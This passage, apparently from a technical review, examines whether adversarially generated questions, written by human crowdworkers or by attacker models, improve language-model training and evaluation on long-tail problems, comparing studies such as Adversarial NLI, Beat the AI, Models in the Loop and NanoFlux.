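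More recent tests help to separate rare facts from rare reasoning. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) contains 15,000 "why" questions based on general rules, such as that nobody can vote in an election held before they were born. Half the questions apply these rules to well-known people, places and events and half to obscure ones, so both halves need the same reasoning. GPT-5.1 got 60.5 percent of the well-known half right and 57.1 percent of the obscure half. OpenAI's o3 got 68.5 and 67.9 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper stresses that every model did worse on obscure names, but the small size of the drop is more striking.

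Recalling rare facts is a bigger problem for models than storing them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5 percent from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall only 63.3 percent of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6 percent from the most-visited. Reasoning narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Calderon and colleagues use page views as a proxy for frequency in training text, but page views measure what readers look up, which is closer to rarity in use.

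Other results are mixed. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that putting mathematics problems into more common wording raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 63.6 to 71.5 percent. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that models with public training data answer factual questions more accurately the more often both the subject and the particular name used for it appear in that data. But *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), which tests what models infer from connectives like "because", found no significant correlation between a connective's frequency and accuracy.

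The largest recent drop is hard to interpret because it combines rarity with difficulty. OLMo 2's accuracy on GSM8K problems fell from 82.0 percent to 25.6 percent when Li and colleagues made the numbers longer, turned them into decimals or wrote them in base 2. Arithmetic in base 2 is unusual, but it also takes more work and allows more mistakes.

An attacker that makes problems harder by inserting obscure names or facts is mostly testing the solver's memory. Training on such problems might teach the solver those facts, but it's a poor way to teach reasoning.

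### Building unlikely statements from rules

Asking a language model for rare problems works badly. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 fill in logical rules with examples, then asked again with the instruction to use less frequent terms. Another language model scored how likely each statement was as text, and the statements meant to be rarer scored as slightly more likely than the originals. This is a problem for any attacker that relies on asking a language model for unusual questions.

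The method proposed instead, LINK, starts from a rule that people have written, such as this one:

a person is allergic to A, dish B contains Z, and Z is a type of A → the person can't eat B

It then searches for values one variable at a time. A language model proposes up to 200 values, and a second model, the judge, removes those that are false or of the wrong type. A third model ranks the rest by how likely the resulting sentences are, and the search keeps the least likely three-quarters before moving on to the next variable. For instance, with butter as Z, it can find saag chicken as B. Because the rule is sound, the judge only has to check simple facts.

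LINK produced less likely text, and crowdworkers judged 84 percent of a sample of its statements correct, compared with 78 percent for GPT-4 working from instructions alone. The researchers used 417 rules to build LINT, a dataset of 54,000 unlikely statements and as many likely ones. When judging whether a statement's conclusion follows, GPT-4 scored 23.6 percent on the likely statements and 18.7 percent on the unlikely ones, a relative drop of 21 percent. People scored 83.1 and 82.4 percent. GPT-4's scores are low because an answer counted only if it was right under all 13 phrasings of the question.

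The people could use search engines and GPT-4 could not, so some of the difference in their performance is again due to memory. LINT's unlikely statements also aren't a sample of what people ask. One concerns whether a plant that vanished in Classical Greece could surround the Belém Tower in Lisbon. It is valid and improbable, but probably few users would need the answer.

### Changing the structure of known problems

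Other researchers start from a benchmark problem and edit it. In GSM-Symbolic, the template method behind the contamination test described earlier, Mirzadeh and colleagues varied names and numbers separately. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, which had little effect. Across fifty sets of equivalent questions, Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were over 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. The researchers reviewed ten samples from each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

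Changing the names and numbers in a problem leaves its structure intact, so it tests whether a solver is consistent but not whether it can handle a new kind of problem. GSM-Symbolic also changed the structure by adding and removing clauses. As problems got longer, accuracy fell on average and varied more. Adding an irrelevant clause, such as a remark that some of the kiwis being counted were smaller than average, cut accuracy by up to 65 percent.

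Longer problems would be harder even for a solver that interpreted every problem correctly. If it gets each step right 98 percent of the time, it solves about 92 percent of four-step problems and 85 percent of eight-step problems. The drop in accuracy when irrelevant clauses are added is better evidence of a gap in the solver's skills, because those clauses add no steps to the solution.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests structure more directly. It takes 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, and edits each in two ways. A "simple" edit keeps the original solution method working, while a "hard" edit changes the problem only a little but makes that method fail. As a made-up example, suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of x² + 4/x². A standard inequality gives 4, at x = √2. Replacing the 4 with a 9 is a simple edit, because the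 same inequality now gives 6. Requiring x to be a whole number is a hard edit, because the inequality still gives 4 but no whole number x produces that value. The correct answer is then 5.

On the hard edits, accuracy fell by about 16 points for o1-mini and 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes applied the familiar method without checking whether it still fit. An attacker should look for this kind of failure, since a user's problem can easily resemble a textbook one but differ in a detail that matters. However, part of the drop probably occurred because an edit that rules out the easy method often makes the problem harder.

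These scores come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so the drops may be larger or smaller for current models. At least some newer models are still inconsistent. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) uses puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to new grids. Models including Qwen3.5-27B often applied a rule correctly to some grids and not to others.

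### Searching for one model's failures

Editing known problems finds only the weaknesses that researchers thought to test. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) use a language model, the attacker, to search for weaknesses in the model being tested, the solver. The attacker receives benchmark questions that the solver got right and wrong, along with the solver's reasoning, and forms a hypothesis about its weaknesses. It writes a new question to test the hypothesis, then revises the hypothesis using feedback from a judge and the solver's answer, and repeats the process. On contract questions, the attacker wrote harder problems when it had access to which answers were wrong, and still harder ones when it had access to the reasoning behind them.

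One of their tests doesn't need an answer key. If a solver forecasts two events, its probabilities should satisfy

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

A solver that answers 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 has made a mistake, whatever happens later, because the last figure should be the product of the first two, 0.3. The attacker's questions produced inconsistency scores about twice as high as the questions it started from did. GPT-4o's inconsistency score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 when DeepSeek-R1 replaced Llama-3.1-70B as the attacker.

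The judge rejected 40 to 70 percent of the proposed questions as invalid, off-topic or too easy, and a check for near-duplicates removed another 20 to 50 percent. To test the judge, Brown and colleagues asked 20 people to label 20 questions. The majority agreed with the judge on all of them, but individual labellers agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. Twenty questions are too few to rule out a substantial share of bad ones. One published question, about the shape of a falling raindrop, includes both "like a hamburger bun" and "different shapes" as options. Large drops flatten into a bun shape, but small ones are nearly round, so either answer is defensible.

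Questions written against a strong model were usually hard for weaker models too. This suggests that the attacker finds weaknesses beyond the quirks of a single model, although questions written against o1-mini were unexpectedly easy for other models. As the forecasting search went on, questions about sports, politics and economics became less common, while technology and AI stayed prominent. These proportions depend on where the attacker succeeded, so they aren't evidence of what users ask about.

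AdvScore, which Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) propose in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, asks that a question stump models but not people. It builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. In the theory's standard form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak. AdvScore rewards a question for the gap between people's chance of answering it and the models' chance, and marks it down if it looks ambiguous. If people have a 90 percent chance and models 30 percent, the gap is 60 points.

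People play the same role here as the second solver in PAIRED, so the score is close to zero both for impossible problems and for valid problems that people and models all fail. As models overtake most people at mathematics, fewer useful training problems will have a large gap between human and model performance, unless the people are experts. The score is better suited to catching broken questions than to finding long-tail failures.

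### Estimating the share of use that is missing

None of these methods indicates how much of actual use a dataset leaves out. For a random sample of use, there is a surprisingly simple way to estimate this, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Alan Turing:

estimated unseen share = number of kinds seen exactly once / sample size

To see why the formula works, suppose a kind has frequency p and the sample has n questions. The sample misses that kind with probability (1 − p)^n, so on average the kind adds p(1 − p)^n to the unseen share. The probability of seeing it exactly once is np(1 − p)^(n−1), and dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1). The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare kind. Summing over all kinds gives the formula.

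In the running example, n is 1,000 and there are 1,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in 5,000. The expected number seen once is

1,000 × 1,000 × (1/5,000) × (1 − 1/5,000)^999 ≈ 164

Everything else is common enough to turn up many times, so the estimate is 164/1,000, or 16.4 percent, which matches the share of use that the benchmark actually misses. In any one sample, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points. The developer can make this estimate without knowing how many kinds exist or how often each occurs.

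The formula can't estimate the unseen share of use from an attacker's problems because they aren't a random sample of use. Suppose an attacker writes 20 problems of each of its 50 favourite kinds, which together make up only 1 percent of use. No kind appears exactly once, so the estimated unseen share is zero, when the true share is 99 percent. The estimate applies only to the source that produced the sample, and zero is about right for the share of this attacker's further problems that would be of new kinds.

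The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind, so someone has to choose a sensible level of detail. If every question with different wording is its own kind, almost everything appears once and the estimate is close to 1, but it may be close to zero if all arithmetic is a single kind.

### Why novelty isn't coverage

Papers on attackers usually report how different their problems are from each other or from the source benchmark. One common measure uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. The distance between embeddings u and v is often

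1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 0 if they point in the same direction and larger the more they diverge. Brown and colleagues discard a question if it lies too close to the original dataset or to an earlier question. NanoFlux uses similarity thresholds too. Another approach groups questions that share many words or short phrases and counts the groups. R-Zero, the self-play system mentioned earlier, does this to discourage repetition.

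Both measures respond more to a problem's subject and wording than to the steps needed to solve it. A problem about kiwis and one about bank deposits can require the same calculation but share few words, so an attacker that rewrote one problem with 20 different stories could pass a distance check each time. Conversely, the versions of the kiwi problem with and without the remark about size are nearly identical as text, so a filter might well discard one of them, even though only one exposes the solver's mistake.

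An embedding that captured solution steps would better measure how different problems are, but it still wouldn't measure coverage. Coverage is the share of all problem kinds, or of all use, that a dataset contains, and comparing the attacker's problems with a benchmark can't establish that total. A thousand valid problems could be far apart and absent from the benchmark, yet still be of kinds that nobody asks. Distance filters are useful for removing duplicates and take little compute, but they can't show that a dataset has reached the tail.

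### What a coverage test would need

A proper test would start from a random sample of real use, since only that shows which kinds matter and how much. It would also need a list of kinds that the developer fixes before seeing the attacker's problems or the solver's errors. Otherwise it's too easy to draw the categories around whatever the attacker happened to find. Labellers would then sort the sample without knowing which questions the solver got wrong, and the developer would measure the error rate for each kind:

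error in use = Σ (share of use for kind k) × (error rate on kind k)

*ConceptARC at Scale* reports accuracy for each of 16 fixed concepts, which reveals differences that an overall average would hide. Strong models do well on spatial ideas such as "above and below" but worse when they have to compare or count objects. However, the concepts aren't weighted by real use, so the results can't show how much these weaknesses would matter to users. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue more broadly, in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that current evaluation practices obscure what happens in the tail.

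The main obstacle is sample size. If one kind of question makes up one in 5,000 logged questions, collecting 100 real examples of it would take about 500,000 logged questions, and the running example has 1,000 such kinds. A developer can instead use the log only to estimate how common each kind is, and have people write extra test questions for the rare ones. Those writers shouldn't see the solver's answers, because they would then write questions to make it fail, which would inflate the error rates.

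A developer could estimate the solver's average accuracy on the tail without testing every kind, by picking 100 of the rare kinds at random and testing ten questions from each. If accuracy is similar across kinds, the estimate would be within about 3 points. Testing the solver on the same 1,000 questions before and after training would be enough to distinguish an attacker that improved the whole tail by 10 points from one that improved only the 50 kinds it generated most often, which would raise the tail's average by half a point.

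## Controlled experiments with human question writers

A solver may learn more from an attacker's problems than from a standard benchmark for reasons other than the attack, since the two sets usually come from different people, who worked from different texts for different pay. A randomised experiment removes these differences. Researchers recruit one pool of writers, show them all the same texts, and randomly assign each writer either to fool a model or simply to write questions. The two groups then have the same skills on average, so if one group's questions train a better solver, the task of fooling a model must be the cause.

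This makes the design the cleanest test of whether trying to fool a model produces better training data. But writers who do this usually see the model's answers and earn a bonus when it fails, and the comparison can't show which of these changed their questions.

In these experiments, the human writers are the attackers, and they try to fool a model called the *target*. The solver later trained on their questions can be the target or a different model. Researchers call this adversarial data collection, or *dynamic adversarial data collection* when the target improves from round to round. The main studies date from 2019 to 2021 and concern reading, not mathematics.

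### Early gains without random assignment

Two projects prompted the controlled experiments. One was *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which covered natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Writers received a passage and a label and had up to five tries (ten in later rounds) to write a statement that fit the label but that the target would misjudge. One passage described a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby pitch. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the target chose "neither".

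Nie and colleagues ran three rounds and trained a stronger target model after each of the first two. In the first round, 18.3 percent of the statements fooled the target and held up when other workers checked them. By the third round, the share had fallen to 8.6 percent overall and 6.9 percent on Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the first two rounds.

Nie and colleagues also replaced part of the ordinary training data with an equal amount of adversarial data. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, rose from 45.1 to 72.6 percent on first-round adversarial statements. On the two standard benchmarks, its accuracy barely changed, falling from 92.5 to 92.3 percent on SNLI and rising from 89.8 to 90.3 percent on MNLI, though Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement. On another team's stress tests, adding the adversarial data to the ordinary data raised accuracy on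 numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 percent but made almost no difference on negation, spelling errors or misleading word overlap. This addition gave the model about 163,000 more examples, so the numerical gain may partly reflect more data.

The other project, *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), used the format of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Human writers tried to fool three models of increasing strength: the older BiDAF, then BERT and RoBERTa. They could submit only questions that the target model got wrong, and the project collected 10,000 training questions for each target. RoBERTa scored 82.8 F1 on other SQuAD questions after training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions. When it trained on the adversarial questions instead, its score fell as the target model got stronger: 80.0 with questions that had fooled BiDAF, 75.1 with those that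 had fooled BERT, and 72.1 with those that had fooled RoBERTa itself.

Mixing the adversarial questions with SQuAD's training data eliminated the drop in SQuAD performance. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on the full SQuAD training set alone and 86.5 after also training on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa. Its score on new questions of the same kind rose from 26.7 to 45.9.

Bartolo and colleagues also tested how much a failure depends on the particular target model. They retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, and it got 19.7 percent of one adversarial set exactly right, although the original BERT had missed every question in it. So roughly a fifth of those failures were specific to one training run. Most of the failures the writers found were more general. Training on questions that had fooled the weak BiDAF model raised RoBERTa's score on RoBERTa-fooling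 questions from 22.1 to 39.9, nearly as high as the 41.0 it reached after training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa itself.

In both projects, however, the ordinary data came from existing benchmarks, which different people had written under different conditions. Neither project could therefore show that trying to fool a model caused the difference.

### A randomised comparison

Kaushik and colleagues filled this gap with a study that took seven months and cost about $50,000. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, one tried to fool ELECTRA (another small language model of the period), and one wrote questions with no model involved. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Each writer wrote five questions per passage and highlighted the answers in the text.

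Every writer earned 75 cents for five questions. The first two groups also got 15 cents for each question that fooled the target, so a writer who succeeded five times doubled their pay. A question counted as fooling the target if the word overlap between the target's answer and the writer's was below 40 percent. Separate workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all the work of any writer whose error rate in that check was 20 percent or more.

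They then built training sets with the same number of questions about each passage. Suppose two of the five questions the adversarial group wrote about a passage fooled BERT. One training set includes those two. A second includes two picked at random from the same five, whether or not they fooled BERT. A third includes two picked at random from the ordinary group's questions about that passage. Repeating this for every passage with at least one question that fooled BERT gave three sets of about 11,300 questions each, and the same procedure for ELECTRA gave three sets of about 14,600. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times each on every set.

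On the adversarial test questions from *Beat the AI*, adversarial training usually helped. RoBERTa answered 21.9 percent of the RoBERTa-fooling questions exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8 percent after training on ordinary questions. But the benefit was inconsistent even on these tests. BERT answered 25.1 percent of the questions written against BiDAF exactly right after adversarial training, compared with 30.1 percent after ordinary training, and ELECTRA gained nothing from training on questions written against ELECTRA.

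The transfer tests used 12 datasets from the 2019 MRQA competition, covering subjects such as biomedicine, news, trivia and school textbooks. Models usually did better on these tests after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones. On 9 of the 12 datasets, BERT did better by a statistically significant margin when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions that had fooled it, and on 6 of those the gap was more than 10 percentage points. On BioASQ, the biomedical dataset, BERT got 35.1 percent of answers exactly right after ordinary training and 23.5 percent after adversarial training.

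Averaging the published exact-match scores over all 12 datasets gives a fuller picture. These are for the training sets with BERT as the target:

| Training questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial group, fooled the target | 23.4 | 38.0 |
| Adversarial group, picked at random | 30.2 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary group | 33.2 | 43.9 |

The widely cited gaps of more than 10 points therefore come from the questions that fooled BERT. Randomly chosen questions from the same writers trailed ordinary ones by 3 points for BERT and just over 1 point for RoBERTa.

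RoBERTa's average would look worse without DROP, a dataset with many questions that require counting or arithmetic. RoBERTa scored 24.4 percent on DROP after ordinary training and 38.1 percent after training on the random adversarial questions. DROP's makers also used a target model to screen out easy questions, so the gain fits the pattern of adversarial data helping on adversarial tests. The gain may also reflect practice with numbers, since 18 of 100 sampled random adversarial questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of 100 ordinary ones.

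Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to the 23,100 questions on which the targets had originally trained. This narrowed BERT's average deficit from 9.8 to 6.1 points for the fooling questions and from 3.0 to 1.8 for the random ones. It didn't make the fooling questions harmless. On SearchQA, a trivia dataset, BERT scored 11.3 percent with the original data alone, 13.6 percent with ordinary questions added and 8.7 percent with fooling questions added. (The published ELECTRA scores for original data plus fooling questions are almost identical to BERT's, digit for digit. That looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored.)

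### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

The two adversarial training sets separate the effect of the adversarial *process*, in which a writer tries to fool a target, from that of adversarial *success*, in which a particular question does fool it. Only the comparison of processes is randomized, because writers were randomly assigned to have a target or not. Keeping only the questions that fooled the target introduces other differences. For BERT, the process lowered scores on the outside tests by about 3 points, and keeping only the successes lowered them by nearly 7 more.

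Broken questions are a likely reason. They tend to be more common among the questions a model gets wrong, and Kaushik and colleagues had only a fifth of the questions checked. In *Beat the AI*, three more people tried to answer each validation and test question. None of the three gave a matching answer for 12 percent of the questions that had fooled BiDAF and 17 percent of those that had fooled RoBERTa. Some of these questions were probably just hard, but a training set with even half that share of errors would be poor.

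Success also skews the mix of questions. Each of BERT's three held-out sets contained 1,130 questions. Those beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the ordinary set to 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 in the fooling set. "Who" questions fell from 220 to 182 to 159, while "what" questions rose from 416 to 492 to 587. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was already good at dates and people, so writers who wanted the bonus stopped asking about them. A solver that trains on the fooling set gets about a third as much practice on the common "when" questions as one that trains on the ordinary set. The attacker thus improves one part of the distribution at the expense of another.

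Some writers earned the bonus with tricks. One asked for the largest number in the passage minus one, although the instructions forbade questions about the structure of the text. Checkers caught most of these questions, but a few remain in the data.

*Adversarial NLI* seems to contradict the finding about success in fooling the target. Nie and colleagues report that statements that had fooled the target were much more valuable for training than other statements from the same writers. However, other workers had confirmed the labels only for the statements that fooled the target, so the difference could come from the confirmation instead. The test sets also consisted entirely of confirmed failures, which favours training data of the same type. Both results make sense if checking the answers matters more than fooling the target.

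### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round of attacks on each target. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few. If the target is retrained between rounds, old tricks stop earning bonuses and writers have to find new ones. Wallace and colleagues argued that after enough rounds, the data should cover most of what makes the task difficult.

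The researchers used only ten paragraphs from old books because running twenty rounds on thousands of passages would have cost too much. The paragraphs covered topics such as Michael Faraday's childhood, yellow fever experiments and signs of a change in the weather. Writers produced statements that did or did not follow from a paragraph. One group had no model to fool, a second tried to fool the same RoBERTa model throughout, and a third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after each round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total.

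Checking was much stricter than in the question-answering study. At least three other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label, and the statement was kept only if all three agreed or, after a disagreement, four out of five did. That left 7,684 statements from the group without a target, 7,102 from the group with the fixed target and 6,911 from the group with the updated one. The groups worked in parallel, and no worker could join more than one. The paper doesn't state that workers were assigned to groups at random, so the experiment is controlled but perhaps not randomised.

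For the test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new statements about the same ten paragraphs, with no target to fool. They removed 21 that crowdworkers often labelled differently. People got 93.2 percent of the remaining statements right.

Ordinary statements were the best training data for the first four rounds, but accuracy from them then levelled off, while accuracy from the adversarial statements kept improving. After round 20, the solver trained on updated-target data scored 84.4 percent and made 26 percent fewer errors than the solver trained on ordinary data, which therefore scored about 79 percent. The solver trained on fixed-target data did significantly better than the ordinary-data solver and significantly worse than the updated-target solver. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues consider them better value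 because adding more ordinary statements had stopped helping.

The advantage also carried over to a different solver. ALBERT, which no writer had attacked, reached 83.1 percent with the ordinary data, 84.6 percent with the fixed-target data and 85.8 percent with the updated-target data. It made 16 percent fewer errors with the updated-target data than with the ordinary data, a smaller gain than RoBERTa's.

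There are two reasons for caution about the test. Its writers loosely followed a list of reasoning types from an error analysis of Adversarial NLI, so the test may lean towards what adversarial writers like to ask. More importantly, it covers only the ten paragraphs used in training. Wallace and colleagues also tried the final solvers on HANS, which tests for over-reliance on word overlap, and on a part of MNLI from unfamiliar genres. All three did about as well there as the initial RoBERTa model, which had seen none of the new statements. Twenty rounds of attack had improved the solver on the training paragraphs, with topics such as Faraday and yellow fever, but had not made it noticeably better at inference in general.

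### A second randomised study with the opposite result

Another experiment with random assignment, published the same year, is harder to reconcile with the first. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) mainly tested whether a model could help writers by suggesting questions. They assigned writers to twenty set-ups and collected 2,000 training questions in each, and three other workers checked every question. Two of the set-ups had no suggestions and differed only in whether writers had a model to fool, so comparing them nearly repeats the earlier experiment's comparison.

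ELECTRA was then trained on each set and tested on the same 12 MRQA datasets. Its average F1 score was 58.8 with the adversarial questions and 52.0 with the ordinary ones, and it scored higher with the adversarial questions on all 12 datasets. The largest gains were on SearchQA, from 16.5 to 36.6, and DROP, from 28.1 to 43.4. The other ten datasets improved by 4.7 points on average. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to both training sets reduced the overall gap to 4 points.

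Winning on 12 datasets is weaker evidence than 12 independent wins would be, because the same trained solver was tested on all of them. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated training runs, and in the earlier study BERT's score on a single dataset could vary by several points between runs. Still, 6.8 points is a large difference to attribute to chance, and the second comparison, which mixed in SQuAD, showed a difference in the same direction.

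Almost all of this gain must come from questions that the target model answered correctly, because writers fooled it with fewer than 2 percent of their questions. The target was an ELECTRA model already trained on earlier adversarial questions. The questions it answered correctly presumably helped because people write more varied or more demanding questions when they are trying to beat a model.

The set-ups with suggestions support this. When a model suggested both questions and answers, and the researchers favoured suggestions that the target got wrong, the share of questions that fooled the target rose as high as 9.5 percent, but the solver averaged 55.5 on the outside datasets, lower than without suggestions. None of the fifteen set-ups that combined suggestions with a target reached 58.8, though several fooled the target more than twice as often. Suggestions could have hurt in other ways,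 for instance by making the questions more alike, but fooling the target more often wasn't enough to produce better training data.

### Why the studies disagree

Wallace and colleagues favour the number of rounds as the explanation, and their results fit it. Ordinary data was better than adversarial data after one round, as in Kaushik and colleagues' study, and worse after twenty. But the group with the fixed target also eventually overtook the ordinary group, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on updating the target. *Models in the Loop* found an advantage with a single round and only 2,000 questions, which means many rounds aren't necessary either.

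Shirali and colleagues proved that the solver can stall after three rounds, but this is a worst case in which it doesn't retain what it learned earlier. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Wallace and colleagues' experiment, where the adversarial data gave better results only after the fourth round. Shirali and colleagues also show that running several such processes and combining the results could reduce error further, though this would be considerably harder to organise. None of these experiments included this approach.

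The number of passages probably matters more. Wallace and colleagues collected about 690 statements per passage, while Kaushik and colleagues' BERT sets had about three questions per passage. It's hard to think of a new statement about Faraday's childhood after several hundred others. Writers with no target have little reason to try, but those with an updated target have to, because their old ideas no longer fool it. With equal numbers of statements, the updated-target group used about 25,600 different word pairs and the ordinary group 23,300. The updated-target group's labels were also harder to guess from the statement alone. A solver that saw only the statement was right 69.7 percent of the time for that group and 75.4 percent for the ordinary group. When every few questions come with a new passage, the passages themselves supply much of this variety.

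The distance between the test and the training passages explains most of the remaining conflict between these two studies. Both found that adversarial data helped on tests close to the training data (the same ten paragraphs in one study, different adversarial questions in the other). Neither found a general advantage on more distant tests. Adversarial data didn't reliably help even on MRQA and MNLI, which are fairly modest shifts.

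Gains on adversarial tests are also weak evidence that a model reads better in general. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that such tests lower most models' scores, but especially the target model's. A solver can therefore improve on these tests partly by losing the target's particular weaknesses.

None of this explains why *Models in the Loop* got the opposite result from Kaushik and colleagues on the same outside tests. Stricter checking may be the reason. Its target model was also much harder to fool, which may have pushed writers towards better questions instead of simple tricks. Bartolo and colleagues themselves point to the small training sets, since variety should matter most when there are few examples. But Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary data was better when examples were few,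 so size can't fully explain the difference. It would at least be easy to test, because Kaushik and colleagues released their questions. Anyone could check 2,000 from each group properly, train ELECTRA on them and see which group gives better results.

For now, the adversarial process could plausibly affect performance on outside tests slightly negatively or moderately positively. The case against training only on successes is stronger, at least when nobody has checked them all.

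### How far this applies to current models

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are old, small models, with a few hundred million parameters each. In the question-answering studies, they marked a stretch of text as the answer without writing out any reasoning. A current model has trained on so many "when" questions that a skewed training set might do it little harm. But it also fails less often, so broken questions would make up a larger share of its apparent failures. The problems with adversarial questions could therefore be larger or smaller for a current model than for these.

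There seems to be no randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trains reasoning models on human-written problems and compares problems written to fool a reasoning model with problems written without one. Recent work does suggest that different models still share weaknesses. For the benchmark *ARCH-B* (2026), researchers screened questions against four models and then tried them on others. The other models scored 59 percent on questions that two of the four had answered correctly, 41 percent on those that only one had, and 29 percent on those that none had. The last group contains only 33 questions. The benchmark is also for testing, so it doesn't show whether training on such questions would help.

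The closest recent counterpart uses a model instead of human writers. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) compares training against a live adversary with an otherwise identical set-up that has no competition, and reports a negative result. Because the most likely explanation was a weak adversary, the researchers followed up with a stronger one, which they refreshed each round to match the latest solver. The experiment varies only the competition, but its adversary is a program, so the result provides little evidence about what a determined human writer could find.

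## Small fine-tuning sets written by an attacking model

A language model can write attacks far more cheaply than people can, and can also supply worked solutions. Anantha and colleagues make one of the boldest claims for this approach in NanoFlux, an Amazon project. They report that a small model scored higher after fine-tuning on 200 generated questions per subject than after fine-tuning on a whole benchmark.

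### How NanoFlux makes its questions

NanoFlux starts from three benchmarks. GSMHard is GSM8K with larger numbers, GenomeBench has 3,332 multiple-choice questions based on experts' discussions of gene editing, and MultiMedQA combines seven medical datasets. Two models take turns as attacker and solver. One is small (Gemma-3-4B, or MedGemma-4B for medicine) and the other is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each turn has six steps:

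1. A program picks seed questions from the benchmark at random, 5 to 7 for GSMHard and GenomeBench and 7 to 12 for MultiMedQA.
2. The attacker merges concepts from the seeds into one new question and writes a worked solution. Its prompt gives it a single goal, which is to write questions that even the best AI systems get wrong.
3. A filter rejects the question if its embedding is too similar to that of an earlier one.
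4. OpenAI's o3, the judge, checks that the question is solvable and the solution correct. It runs Python code for mathematics and searches the web for facts.
5. The solver attempts the question without seeing the attacker's solution, and o3 marks the attempt.
6. The question enters the dataset if the solver fails, or if it succeeds by reasoning that looks very different from the attacker's.

The two models then swap roles, and the process repeats until the dataset has 200 questions.

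Swapping roles is meant to stop one model's quirks from dominating the data. Every other turn, a 4-billion-parameter model writes the answer key and Claude attempts the question. Most questions that survive such a turn are ones where Claude's answer disagrees with the small model's key. They expose Claude's weaknesses, although the small model will train on them. Because Claude is much stronger, the key is probably wrong when the two disagree, so the accuracy of these questions depends on whether o3 caught the bad keys in step 4. Anantha and colleagues report that running code cut o3's errors in grading the attacker's mathematics by 27 percent, which leaves almost three-quarters of them. They don't report how many of the 200 questions each attacker wrote.

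### The headline results

The scores below are percentages of correct answers on each source benchmark.

| Gemma-4B | GSMHard | GenomeBench | MultiMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.1 | 52.8 | 35.6 |
| After the full benchmark dataset | 57.4 | 57.6 | 44.7 |
| After 200 NanoFlux questions | 63.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |

Fine-tuning on the 200 questions also took between a third and a fourteenth of the computation, not counting the computation used to generate them. Generating each dataset took 8 to 12 GPU hours, plus calls to Claude and o3, while fine-tuning on it took 2 to 3 GPU hours.

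It's unclear which model produced the medical scores. The results table lists Gemma-4B, but the text describes the fine-tuned medical model as MedGemma-4B, which had already been trained on biomedical text. If 35.6 percent is plain Gemma's score, some of the apparent gain over the untrained model comes from that earlier training.

A more serious question is which part of each benchmark the seeds came from. Anantha and colleagues write only that they sampled them at random from the benchmark datasets. GenomeBench has 2,671 training questions and 661 test questions. If the program drew from both, with six seeds per question, 200 finished questions would use about 1,200 seeds, and the share of test questions that served as a seed at least once would be

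1 − (1 − 1/3332)^1200 ≈ 0.30

Merging would disguise those test questions, but the solver would still have trained on their subject matter. This is not a problem if the seeds came only from the training questions. That is harder to determine for GSMHard, because its makers released it without a training split.

### Harder questions and better solutions

Anantha and colleagues also varied the size, complexity and quality of the training set, and these tests are more informative than the headline scores. On GSMHard, the model scored 61.1 percent after training on 50 questions and 64.1 percent after training on 200, so about 13 of the 16 points gained came from the first 50. On MultiMedQA, the score peaked at 69.0 percent with 150 questions and fell to 66.4 percent with 200.

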